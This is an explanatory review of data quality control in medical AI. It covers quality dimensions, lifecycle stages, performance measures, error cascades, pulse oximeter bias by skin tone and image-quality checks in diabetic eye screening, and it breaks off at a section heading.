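# Quality control of data in medical AI, from collection to clinical feedback

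## What data quality means in medical AI and which stages data pass through

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from the records of past patients and applies them to new patients. Some systems read images such as chest X-rays. Others take ordinary clinical measurements and return a probability. ADNEX, for example, estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. Much of the data for these systems comes from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's care.

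*A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* gives insurance claims and clinical decisions as the original uses of medical data. Research and AI development reuse the data later, and the original purposes can affect what gets recorded. In *A Framework for Transparent Reporting of Data Quality Analysis*, Wassell, Butler-Henderson and Verspoor (2026) note that a clinician choosing among similar diagnosis codes may pick one because it qualifies for reimbursement. This does not harm the patient being treated, but a model trained on the code as if it were an exact diagnosis learns something slightly wrong.

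In medicine, the correct answers needed to check data and predictions can also be hard to obtain. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) notes that accuracy is hard to measure because experienced practitioners sometimes disagree on the diagnosis. Even a clear answer may come late. For example, nobody can check a prediction of death within a year until the year is over.

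### Fitness for use

The usual definition of data quality goes back to the quality engineer Joseph Juran, who called data good when they are "fit for use". *Frameworks, Dimensions, Definitions of Aspects, and Assessment Methods* (Declerck, Kalra and colleagues, 2024) uses blood pressure as an example. Routine readings may be accurate and complete enough for managing a patient's hypertension but not for a trial of a new blood pressure drug, which needs more precise and more standardised measurements. Schwabe and colleagues distinguish quality in this sense from data integrity, which means keeping a dataset accurate and consistent over its whole life, so a hospital can preserve a record faithfully for decades even if it is unsuitable for a given model.

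General checks can miss errors that matter to a particular study. *Beyond Missingness* (Razzaghi, Wieand and colleagues, 2026) describes a research network that tests all clinical procedures as one group, to see that each has a valid code. If the software that extracts the data turns the code for a specific kind of biopsy into a vaguer but valid one, the data still pass the network's check. A study that depends on those biopsies can no longer identify them, and nobody finds out until someone tests the data for that study's needs.

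### The common dimensions

Researchers divide data quality into dimensions that they can check more or less separately. An, Lim and Lee (2025), in *Challenges for Data Quality in the Clinical Data Life Cycle*, found six that recur in work on electronic health record (EHR) data: completeness, plausibility, concordance, currency, interoperability and security.

Completeness means that the data someone needs are there. *Health Information Exchange*, a review of work from 2024, describes a study in which the share of hospital records without the patient's race fell from 34.7% to 21.2%. As the share fell, racial disparities in hospital admissions became easier to see. Missing data can also endanger patients. *Differences in changes of data completeness*, a study of three surgical departments in Germany, cites a test in which a decision support system running on incomplete data gave incorrect or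 even unsafe recommendations in up to 77% of cases.

"Complete" has several meanings, though. A record can hold everything the doctor observed at a visit and still lack a type of data that a later study needs. A healthy person who sees a doctor once every few years has a thin record because there was little to write down. Keeping only the fuller records therefore makes a dataset more complete but less representative of the population. *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records* reports that such filters select sicker patients who seek care more often.

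Plausibility means that a value could be true given everything else in the record. *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* gives the example that a patient's date of birth has to come before the date of treatment. Plausible values can still be false. If a nurse types 120/80 for every patient, the readings will pass any check on the range of blood pressures.

Concordance usually means that entries that should agree do agree. In an example from Razzaghi and colleagues, a patient with leukaemia should have some record of chemotherapy; if there is none, either the diagnosis or the treatment record should be checked. An and colleagues instead use the word for data stored according to a standard structure. The reviews that Declerck and colleagues grouped under this term all refer to agreement, which is the more useful sense for medical AI.

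An and colleagues define currency as data being available promptly when someone needs them. Wassell and colleagues give the example of clinicians who share a patient's care and may need each other's entries at once, while a researcher may manage with monthly updates. Under other definitions, data are current if they still describe the patient. For example, a correct kidney test result from last week can be useless if the patient deteriorated overnight.

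Interoperability means that systems can exchange data and interpret the data they receive. If a woman has a heart attack and is treated at the hospital across town, her usual hospital may have no record of it, and a model running there will assess her as if her heart were healthy. Security means that only authorised people can read or change the data. It protects patients' safety as well as their privacy, because an intruder who deletes a penicillin allergy from a record puts the patient at risk and corrupts any model trained on that record.

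Researchers have not settled on the names or number of these dimensions. Declerck and colleagues compared 22 published reviews and counted 23 terms for dimensions, with 62 definitions. One review defined plausibility in almost the same words that others used for completeness. For AI, it also matters a great deal whether the patients in a dataset resemble the patients the model will serve, and the six dimensions leave this out. According to Schwabe and colleagues, frameworks for EHR data often assess individual records and neglect the population. Their METRIC framework for training data covers this gap. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* likewise includes representativeness and fairness between groups of patients among its seven dimensions.

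### Quality control and quality assurance

Quality control means the checks that find defects in data at a given point, such as a query that counts missing diagnosis codes. Quality assurance is the set of standing rules and responsibilities around those checks. It covers who runs the query, how many missing codes are too many, who asks the clinic why they are missing, and where all of this is recorded. The literature does not always distinguish between the two terms. An and colleagues use "data quality management", which covers everything from the creation of data to their use and is closest to quality assurance.

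Wassell and colleagues show why a hospital needs both automated quality measurements and information about how its data were recorded and converted. An automated report might show that 15% of diagnosis codes are missing, but the cause isn't clear from that figure alone. The figure is easier to interpret if the report also includes the fact that the clinic requires a diagnosis only for billable visits, and that the conversion software translated 92% of the codes. Gaps caused by the billing rule call for a policy change, while an engineer would need to look at the untranslated codes.

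Quality assurance can fail without quality control. Wassell and colleagues studied 57,570 injury records from Australian occupational health clinics, where policy required every clinician to record which side of the body was injured. A check of individual clinicians showed that some never filled in the field and others always entered the same side, so the policy alone was not enough to judge the field fit for reuse.

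### The stages

Data for a medical AI system pass through six stages:

- Collection: clinicians, patients and devices create the entries.
- Labelling: someone attaches the answer that the model should learn, such as "pneumonia".
- Storage and conversion: databases hold the entries, link them across sources and translate them into common formats.
- Analysis: developers select and clean the data, then train and test a model.
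- Use by a deployed model: the finished model receives data about current patients.
- Feedback from the clinic: the model's output changes care or records, and these become data in their turn.

An and colleagues divide the process differently, into a cycle of four stages. In planning, an organisation sets data standards and a strategy for quality. Construction covers collecting, cleaning and labelling data, and what they call data learning. In operation, staff assess the data they have loaded and repair them. Utilisation means sharing the results of those assessments and making improvements, with public bodies and research institutes as the main users.

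Wassell and colleagues divide the path by who holds the data. The organisation that generates the data creates, transforms and reuses them; the organisation that receives them transforms and reuses them again, often without knowing the local habits behind the entries. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) follows the AI system instead of the data, from design through data management, development and implementation to maintenance. The schemes line up only roughly:

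| Stage | An and colleagues | Wassell and colleagues | National Academy of Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Construction | Generation | Data management |
| Labelling | Construction | Not named | Not named |
| Storage and conversion | Construction, operation | Transformation | Data management |
| Analysis | Construction, operation | Reuse | Development |
| Use by a deployed model | No stage of its own | Reuse | Implementation |
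| Feedback from the clinic | Utilisation, in part | Reuse, in part | Maintenance |

Planning has no row in the table because it happens before any data exist and belongs to quality assurance. The larger difference is in the bottom of the table. The four-stage cycle sends lessons back to the people who manage the data, but it has no place for a model that takes in live data and changes the care that produces them. The Academy's scheme includes such a model, with a warning that care and data may change after launch and that the AI tool may itself change the workflow and outcomes around it.

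The four-stage cycle still deserves attention because of the literature review behind it. An and colleagues searched PubMed in October 2023 for English-language articles published since 2010. They retrieved 82,346 articles, narrowed these to 851 by title and abstract, and ended with 105. Of those, 44 concerned frameworks, 32 measures of quality and 20 software tools, while 9 drew on interviews with experts. Completeness came up in 94 papers. The counts for the other dimensions need care because the text ranks plausibility second with 72 mentions, but the paper's table gives concordance 81, and plausibility's figures for the four stages add up to 89.

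An and colleagues' main finding about the field is that no gold standard exists for assessing the quality of EHR data, and that automated tools follow no common standard either. A year later, Wassell and colleagues still found no universal test of fitness for use. An and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their review. One author selected the studies, with a colleague cross-checking; the search covered a single database, although trial searches elsewhere gave similar results; and no clinical experts validated the six dimensions. These weaknesses cast little doubt on the lack of a gold standard, which is unsurprising given the many competing definitions that Declerck and colleagues report.

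### Labels and measures of performance

Because there is no standard test for data, developers often judge data by how well a model trained on them performs. This involves labels, which are the answers attached to cases, such as "pneumonia" or "died within 14 days". A reference standard is the best available way of establishing the true answer, such as a biopsy or a panel of experts, but labels often come from a source that is easier to obtain, such as a billing code.

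In a hypothetical example, a model estimates the risk of pneumonia for each of 1,000 patients with a cough, and an expert panel then decides who has it.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

To act on these risks, a clinic needs a threshold above which the model flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. At a threshold of 10%, the model flags 90 of the 100 people with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, here 490 of 900, or 54%. A threshold of 50% raises specificity to 94% but lowers sensitivity to 50%.

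Choosing between the two thresholds is a medical decision. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries settled on a range of thresholds from 5% to 40%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The case has the higher score in 62,100 of them and the same score in 21,800, so the AUROC is (62,100 + 21,800 / 2) / 90,000, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

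Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. The invented model is perfectly calibrated: 40 of the 400 people it put at 10% had pneumonia. A model can be badly calibrated and still have a high AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk ADNEX predicts by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, because the order of the patients would stay the same. Yet even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. A high AUROC therefore does not prove that the data behind a model were sound. If a laboratory reported results in the wrong units, for instance, every predicted risk might shift while the ranking barely changed.

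All of these figures also depend on the panel's verdict being correct. If the panel missed ten cases of pneumonia, every number computed from the table would be wrong, and a reader could not detect the error from the table.

### Three bodies of data

Quality control has to cover training data and test data, and the same defect affects each differently. A model learns from training data, so errors there become part of the model. Developers measure the model on test data, so errors there distort the measurement. If training and test data share a defect, the model can score well because of it.

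Van Calster and colleagues call validation internal when the test data come from the same population as the training data, and external when they come from another place, period or setting. The ADNEX developers built their model on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.91, which is good evidence of how well the model performed for those women in those years.

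The data a model receives in use are harder to control than its training data. Developers can spend months checking a training set, and frameworks such as METRIC are used to assess fixed datasets like these. Live data arrive one patient at a time, from equipment and staff that change, and the model has to produce its answer before anyone knows the correct one. Until then, a hospital can check only whether the input values are present, plausible and recent, and whether they resemble the training data.

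## How a defect at one stage grows at the next

Hospital data change hands many times. A clinician's entry becomes a developer's training example, and a blood test becomes the input to a finished model. An early error can do harm much later, to people who had no part in it. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) used the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a problem in the data builds up over time into failures at later stages. Defects spread between stages in four main ways, and one defect may spread in several of them before anyone notices.

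### Copying a defect

In the simplest case, people pass a defect on without changing it. Clinicians often paste old notes into new ones, which copies any errors too. In the National Academies' *Data for Artificial Intelligence Readiness* (2025), an account of a symposium session, Caroline Chung of the MD Anderson Cancer Center explains that copied errors mislead data scientists more than doctors. Doctors notice the inconsistencies and settle them by talking to one another, but a data scientist has only the written record. A data scientist may therefore mistake a wrong diagnosis pasted into ten later notes for one that was confirmed ten times.

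Whole datasets spread in the same way. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where people share data and practise analysing them. Neither dataset came with any information on when, where, why or how it was collected. The researchers could not establish that either was authentic, though this does not prove that the data are false. They found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models on the two datasets. Three of the models showed evidence of use in clinical practice, a medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), whose researchers took part in the study, reports that journals have since retracted seven articles that used the datasets. The datasets could spread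 this far without anyone making a new mistake, because each user only had to assume that somebody earlier had checked them.

### Hiding a defect

Some data preparation steps hide a defect without fixing it. One is imputation, which fills in a missing value with an estimate, such as the average for similar patients. Suppose a hospital has no kidney test results for 50 patients because they went straight to intensive care. If an analyst fills the gaps with the hospital's average, the table becomes complete and every value passes a range check, but 50 of the sickest patients now appear to have average kidney function. Marking which values are estimates limits the damage. Chung described a published dataset that contained a large amount of unmarked imputed data, which hundreds of researchers used without knowing the values were estimates.

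Averaging can hide a defect before anyone makes a table. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner images the body in slices, and a thick slice averages the signal from more tissue than a thin one. In brain scans from a network of clinical trials, Chung's group found slices 1 to 5 millimetres thick, most of them 4 millimetres. A tumour that is visible in 1-millimetre slices can disappear in 3-millimetre slices. A patient who moves to a hospital that uses thinner slices may therefore seem to have suddenly developed stage 4 cancer when only the scan has changed.

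A test set hides any defect it shares with the training data. The two sets can easily share a defect because developers usually take the labels for both from the same records. If those records omit the disease in a certain kind of patient, the model learns to miss it in those patients, and the test counts each miss as a correct answer.

### Turning scattered errors into a rule

A single missed diagnosis affects one patient. If many doctors miss the diagnosis in the same sort of patient for the same reason, their errors form a pattern in the records. A model trained on those records can repeat the error in every patient of that sort, including patients at hospitals where doctors used to get the diagnosis right.

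Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, showed how readily a model learns a consistent error. They moved every tumour outline in a training set of brain MRI scans by the same distance, trained four models to outline the tumours, and measured how well the models' outlines overlapped the correct ones. A shift of five pixels lowered the overlap score by about 10%. A shift of 30 pixels, far larger than is realistic, lowered it by about 53% for three of the models and 27% for the fourth, which also learned from the difference between healthy and diseased scans. Nothing in the shifted outlines showed where the tumours really were, so the models learned to draw them in the wrong place.

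### Returning a model's output as data

A model influences what staff do and record once a hospital uses it. They are likely to test the patients it flags, so they record more disease in those patients than in others. Predictions can also sway the people who judge outcomes. Staff have to assess delirium, a state of confusion, by judgement. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes an update to a delirium model in which the assessors could not see the model's predictions. Even good treatment can distort the records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* explains that if doctors act on a warning and prevent a dangerous fall in blood pressure, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

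Text written by AI can also become training data. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, simulated an extreme version of this. They trained a language model on real radiology reports, then trained a fresh copy only on reports the first had written, and continued for four generations. By the last generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports. Across the whole study, the rate of false reassurance, where a model issues a reassuring report despite life-threatening disease, tripled to 40%. Hospitals are unlikely to see such a rapid decline, because their doctors keep writing new reports, while the experiment added no new human text. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved the variety of the reports.

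### A worked example

Suppose 500 of a hospital's patients have a disease, but the hospital's labels record only 400 of them. The other 100 all have unusual symptoms, and their doctors never tested them for it. A model trained on these labels learns that such symptoms do not point to the disease. It finds 360 of the 400 recorded cases and none of the other 100. The developers can check it only against the labels, so they report a sensitivity of 360/400, or 90%. The true sensitivity is 360/500, or 72%.

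The hospital starts using the model on a new group of 10,000 patients, again with 500 cases. Some test results are now missing because of a fault in the laboratory feed, which cuts the model's detections by a tenth, to 324 of the 500 cases (65%). The documentation still gives a sensitivity of 90%, because nobody has repeated the test.

Doctors come to rely on the model and test only the patients it flags, so the new records contain 324 cases. The developers retrain the model on those records, perhaps after an engineer has repaired the feed, and the retrained model finds 90% of the recorded cases. In a third group with 500 cases, it would find 292 (58%), but the developers would again report 90%.

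| Step | Cases on record | Cases found | Reported sensitivity | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the original labels | 400 | 360 | 90% | 72% |
| Use with the broken feed | 400 | 324 | 90%, from the earlier test | 65% |
| Retraining on flagged cases only | 324 | 292 | 90% | 58% |

The result depends heavily on which 100 cases the labels omit. If the omissions are random, the 100 unrecorded patients resemble the 400 recorded ones, and the model cannot distinguish the two groups. A threshold that catches 90% of the recorded cases also catches about 90 of the unrecorded ones. The model therefore finds about 450 of the 500 cases, and the reported sensitivity of 90% is correct.

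Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the mathematics of this contrast. Their survey covers data in which some cases have a label, while everyone without one may or may not be a case. Let y = 1 mean that a patient has the disease and s = 1 that the records show it. For a patient with characteristics x, the chance that a true case gets a label is

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x).

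If omissions are random, this chance is the same for everyone. In the example it is 400/500, or 0.8, and so

Pr(s = 1 | x) = 0.8 × Pr(y = 1 | x).

A model trained on the records estimates the left-hand side, so its risks are all a fifth too low, but it ranks the patients correctly. The recorded cases are a fair sample of all cases, so the measured sensitivity is right.

Even when omissions are random, they distort the results. The model finds 90 unrecorded cases, but the developers will count them as false alarms, so the model looks less precise than it is. If a clinic acts on risks of 10% or more, it will overlook a patient whose true risk is 12%, because the model puts that risk at 9.6%. Dividing each prediction by 0.8 would correct this, but the developers cannot work out that figure from the records alone because, as Bekker and Davis point out, a disease with few recorded cases may be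 rare or may often go unrecorded.

Omissions in medical records are seldom random. Whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on social position and on how bad the symptoms are, and *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that real datasets often violate the assumption of randomness. In an intermediate case, doctors are more likely to overlook patients who more closely resemble healthy people. Bekker and Davis prove that the ranking of patients remains correct in this case. But the model's measured sensitivity will be too high, because the recorded cases are the easier ones to detect.

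### What practitioners report

*Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan et al., 2021) reports the first study the team knew of to define and measure data cascades. Between May and July 2020, the researchers interviewed 53 AI practitioners by video and phone, for about 75 minutes each. Of these, 23 were in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. Health was the largest field, with 19 people; others worked on farming, credit, road safety or wildlife. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a project.

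The researchers sorted the causes into four groups. The shares below add up to more than 100% because some people reported several.

| Trigger | Share of interviewees | Example from health |
|---|---|---|
| A messy physical world | 54.7% | A clinic does not service its eye camera every year, and errors enter the images |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | Developers take 90% of their data from one hospital and expect the model to work everywhere |
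| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Doctors stop recordings early, which leaves 25% to 30% of them too short to use |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Collaborators change the structure of the data, and a team loses four months of medical robotics data |

Cascades that began in the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the model was in use. Teams had little warning because they tracked the accuracy of the whole system but did not measure data quality separately. Many cascades were avoidable. For example, when one health practitioner in India gave data collectors a live indicator of data quality, the quality improved.

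The 92% is the share of interviewees who described a cascade when researchers asked them about data problems. The researchers recruited interviewees through professional networks, did not inspect their projects, and pooled all the fields in the percentages. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how many medical models suffer a cascade. It is better evidence of how cascades start and why teams notice them late.

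More recent interviews suggest that careful organisations have the same trouble. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. None of the practitioners worked in medicine, and nine of them worked on cars or other safety-critical systems. Teams typically looked after one data source, one model or one set of checks, and no one was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Sambasivan and colleagues had traced cascades largely to the neglect of data work, but Gopinath and colleagues found defects spreading even in mature development environments, because once a defect is in a model, people see only odd behaviour and have to guess the cause.

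One interviewee, an automotive engineer, described lane markings that annotators had misplaced in laser scans. Automatic checks could not catch these errors, and there were too many scans for people to inspect. The team trained a model on the annotations and flagged scans on which it performed unusually badly as probably mislabelled. This finds many errors, but it can miss a defect that the annotations share, because the model was trained on them. Another interviewee analysed car crashes. The worst crashes destroy the recording hardware, so a collection of 10,000 crashes can look thorough and still lack most of the fatal ones.

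These accounts come from a small group in other industries, and one researcher coded them. They don't include failure rates for hospitals. But hospitals have similar handovers. A laboratory, a records department and a model supplier can each check their own part without anyone following a test result from the blood sample to the prediction.

*From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) also reviews 27 studies of AI inside machines such as vehicles and industrial equipment. One study simulated the monitoring of aircraft hydraulics. As a sensor drifted away from correct readings over successive rounds of training, the model's sensitivity fell from 91.1% to 78.3%. Removing the corrupted contributions restored much of the loss. The review describes a risk that recurs across the studies. A defect that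 enters before training becomes part of the baseline, the data that a monitor later uses to define normal, so the monitor may miss the defect or detect only a later symptom.

The reviewers pieced this pattern together from separate studies, and none of the 27 covered the whole life cycle. They state that the pattern is not universal. Trusted reference data, a second sensor, checks during training or independent evidence of where data came from can interrupt it, although a value with a known origin can still be wrong.

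The worked example shows why independence matters. A monitor that compared new patients with the training records would raise no alert for people with unusual symptoms, because those records contain many such people, all marked as healthy. Testing patients whom the model had not flagged would reveal the missed cases. Ignoring false alarms, when the model finds 324 cases, the other 176 are among the 9,676 unflagged patients. A random sample of 1,000 of these patients should contain about 18 people with the disease.

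### When defects do not grow

Random errors in training data often cancel out, so defects do not always grow at the next stage. If one radiologist draws a tumour slightly too large and another slightly too small, a model trained on thousands of outlines can still learn roughly where the true edge is. Vorontsov and Kadoury tested this by warping the outlines at random. Small distortions made no measurable difference, and unrealistically large ones lowered the overlap score by only 4% to 6%. The researchers also cut away half of each tumour's area on average. This did no harm when the size and position of the missing piece varied widely, but always removing the left side lowered the score by 5% to 8%. That loss is modest for such a crude error, so even consistent defects differ a good deal in how much damage they do.

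In *Robustness study of noisy annotation in deep learning based medical image segmentation* (2020), models trained with 10% or 20% noisy cases did not perform significantly differently from a model trained on clean ones, though this does not rule out a small difference.

The warping experiment was an easier test than training on a hospital dataset would be. Each outline was distorted differently every time a model saw it, so the versions it trained on were right on average. Hospital datasets often have one outline per scan, and its error stays the same throughout training. Vorontsov and Kadoury also assigned some outlines to the wrong scans and kept those mismatches fixed. Performance fell far more than when they discarded the same share of the data, so a developer who suspects such mix-ups is better off with a smaller dataset.

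Averaging also needs many patients, but a model in use makes each prediction for one patient. If that patient's potassium reading is wrong, thousands of correct readings from other people do not fix the prediction.

Training data can be too clean. Sambasivan and colleagues heard of eye disease models that were trained on spotless images and then failed in use because of specks of dust. A few practitioners added noise to their training images so that the model would learn to ignore it.

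An error that ruins data for one task may hardly matter for another. Chung told the symposium that research looking for general patterns can tolerate some noise, while a prediction about an individual patient needs high-quality inputs. In the worked example, the broken laboratory feed made the model miss 36 patients it would otherwise have detected. A planner using the model's output to forecast how many beds the hospital will need could correct for a steady loss of a tenth, but the 36 patients would still go undetected.

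## Errors at collection and checks at the point of capture

Data enter a medical AI system when an instrument takes a reading, someone takes an image, or someone writes in a patient's record. Some errors are invisible even at the bedside, but mistakes are easiest to correct at this point because the patient is still there. A nurse can repeat a measurement or retake a photograph, whereas an analyst a year later can only compare one entry with another.

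### Readings from instruments

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions depending on how much oxygen it carries. The device uses these proportions to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. The reference standard is a blood gas test, in which a machine analyses blood from an artery.

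Skin pigment distorts a pulse oximeter's estimate of blood oxygen. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) links the error to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths and proposes single-wavelength sources as a remedy.

The best-known evidence came from Sjoding and colleagues in December 2020 (summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020). Among University of Michigan hospital patients whose oximeters read 92% to 96%, blood gas tests showed a true saturation below 88% in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from White patients. In a second group, from several hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6%. These patients had occult hypoxaemia, meaning they were short of oxygen despite a reassuring oximeter reading.

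Sjoding and colleagues used race as a stand-in for skin tone. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) measured skin tone directly with a handheld instrument. The study, EXAKT, tested five fingertip oximeters on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. England's National Health Service had supplied the devices for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. On average, the oximeters read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin.

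That small difference mattered because patients in the home scheme were supposed to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements from patients with darker skin, depending on the oximeter model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with lighter skin. The choice of device also mattered a great deal, because the worst one missed more cases in light-skinned patients than the best one missed in dark-skinned patients.

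Calibration and certification catch only some measurement errors. Calibration compares a device with a reference of known value at regular intervals, so it can reveal a sensor that has drifted but not an error that arises in the patient's skin. Manufacturers also test oximeters on volunteers, and regulators judge the results by the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a device is exact in 18 volunteers and reads 4 points too high in the other six, who have dark skin. Its root mean square error is √(6 × 4² / 24), or 2 points, which is within the 4 points that the international standard of 2017 allows.

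*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports laboratory tests of 34 oximeters on healthy adults. Twenty-eight met the 2017 standard, but only one met the criteria that the researchers expected from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Eleven of the 34 read higher in people with darker skin. In simulations, 18 of the devices could pass or fail depending on which volunteers took part, so a pass or fail in a small trial is weak evidence. The FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), makes nonbinding recommendations for testing and labeling the devices to account for skin pigment.

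Range checks at data entry catch few pulse oximeter errors, because a false reading of 95% is as plausible as a true one. Subtracting the average error for each racial group would not fully correct these errors either. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found average overestimates of 2.60 points for Black patients, 2.47 for Asian patients and 1.58 for white patients, but the gap between groups widened as the readings fell. A fixed subtraction would therefore leave a disparity at the low readings where doctors decide on treatment. It would also ignore differences in skin tone within each group and differences between hospitals' devices.

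### Models that receive those readings

If every oximeter read two points high in every patient, a model trained on the readings would learn to treat 94% as 92%, and its predictions would not suffer. Errors that differ between patients make its predictions worse, because the same reading of 94% can then correspond to different true values.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) measured how much oximeter errors harm model predictions. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received oximeter readings or blood gas results. The data covered 34,252 intensive care patients in the United States and included 163,396 pairs of measurements taken within five minutes of each other. Where the oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the model's sensitivity for death in hospital was 0.59 with oximeter readings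 and 0.63 with blood gas results.

In those same cases, the oximeter model had higher overall accuracy even though it missed more deaths, because it classified more patients as healthy and most patients survived. The models had nearly the same AUROC. A developer who checked only accuracy and AUROC would not have noticed the additional missed deaths.

The comparison found no statistically significant loss for Black patients as a group. Hidden low oxygen was uncommon in every group (3.8% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients), and race is a rough guide to skin tone, so averaging across the group may have diluted the effect. A review by skin tone or by size of error is more informative. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) describes a different dataset in which oximeters agreed acceptably with blood gas tests on average but missed low oxygen in 18.9% of observations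 from people with dark skin and 6.6% of those from people with light skin.

Martins and colleagues recommend that hospitals run similar comparisons before they install a model. The comparisons require patients who had both tests, and doctors mostly order blood gas tests for seriously ill people, so the results may not hold on an ordinary ward.

Imaging has this problem too, as the tumours that disappeared in thick MRI slices showed. At the National Academies symposium, Dan Sullivan of Duke University described the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance, a radiology group that tries to make measurements from scans more consistent. Its principle is that no measurement is complete without a statement of its uncertainty. Without one, nobody can tell whether a lung nodule that measured 8 millimetres last year and 9 this year has grown. Sullivan also noted that no national programme certifies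 the quality of such measurements, so centres largely decide for themselves whether to follow a shared scanning protocol.

### Photographs taken in the clinic

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and a photograph of the back of the eye can show the damage in time for treatment. In Thailand, nurses took the photographs and specialists elsewhere needed up to ten weeks to read them. Google developed an AI system that could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

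Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a system to read eye photographs. They found that the system required better images than the clinics could reliably provide. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing rejected photographs that they thought showed healthy eyes.

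The researchers then changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records and referral was no longer automatic (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

Google's system later went into wide use in Tamil Nadu, India, where it had screened about 600,000 patients by the time of an evaluation. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the system with three ophthalmologists, who each graded a random sample of 4,537 images from 2019 to 2023. The system rejected 20.9% of the images, about the same share as in Thailand, while the ophthalmologists found 13.1% unusable. The developers had set a strict threshold so that the diagnostic model would receive better images. On gradable images, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% for severe disease. It still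 referred every patient in the sample with severe disease, because it also referred patients when it rejected an image or found moderate disease.

An image-quality check can also be too lax. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a different system, at a health centre in Punjab, that accepted 682 of 686 eyes, although human graders judged 50 of them ungradable. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had a cataract, a clouding of the lens that hides the retina, and the software rejected none of the 21. The system also missed about a fifth of the eyes that needed referral, though the published figures don't show how many of these misses were due to poor images.

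Other programmes fall between these extremes or do better than both:

- *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports that 99.8% of 1,996 images were gradable in a programme that used one camera model and identical lighting throughout.
- In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), one algorithm could not analyse 5.7% of patients and another could not analyse 7.8%, because images were missing. The second algorithm requires two images of each eye, a difficulty for anyone who has only one eye.
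- *DeepQuality improves infant retinopathy screening* found quality problems in 58.3% of more than two million photographs of infants' eyes, with large differences between hospitals.

A strict protocol can prevent most failures caused by the room and the camera, but it is much harder to follow in a crowded clinic, and it cannot prevent failures caused by cataracts.

### Setting a quality gate

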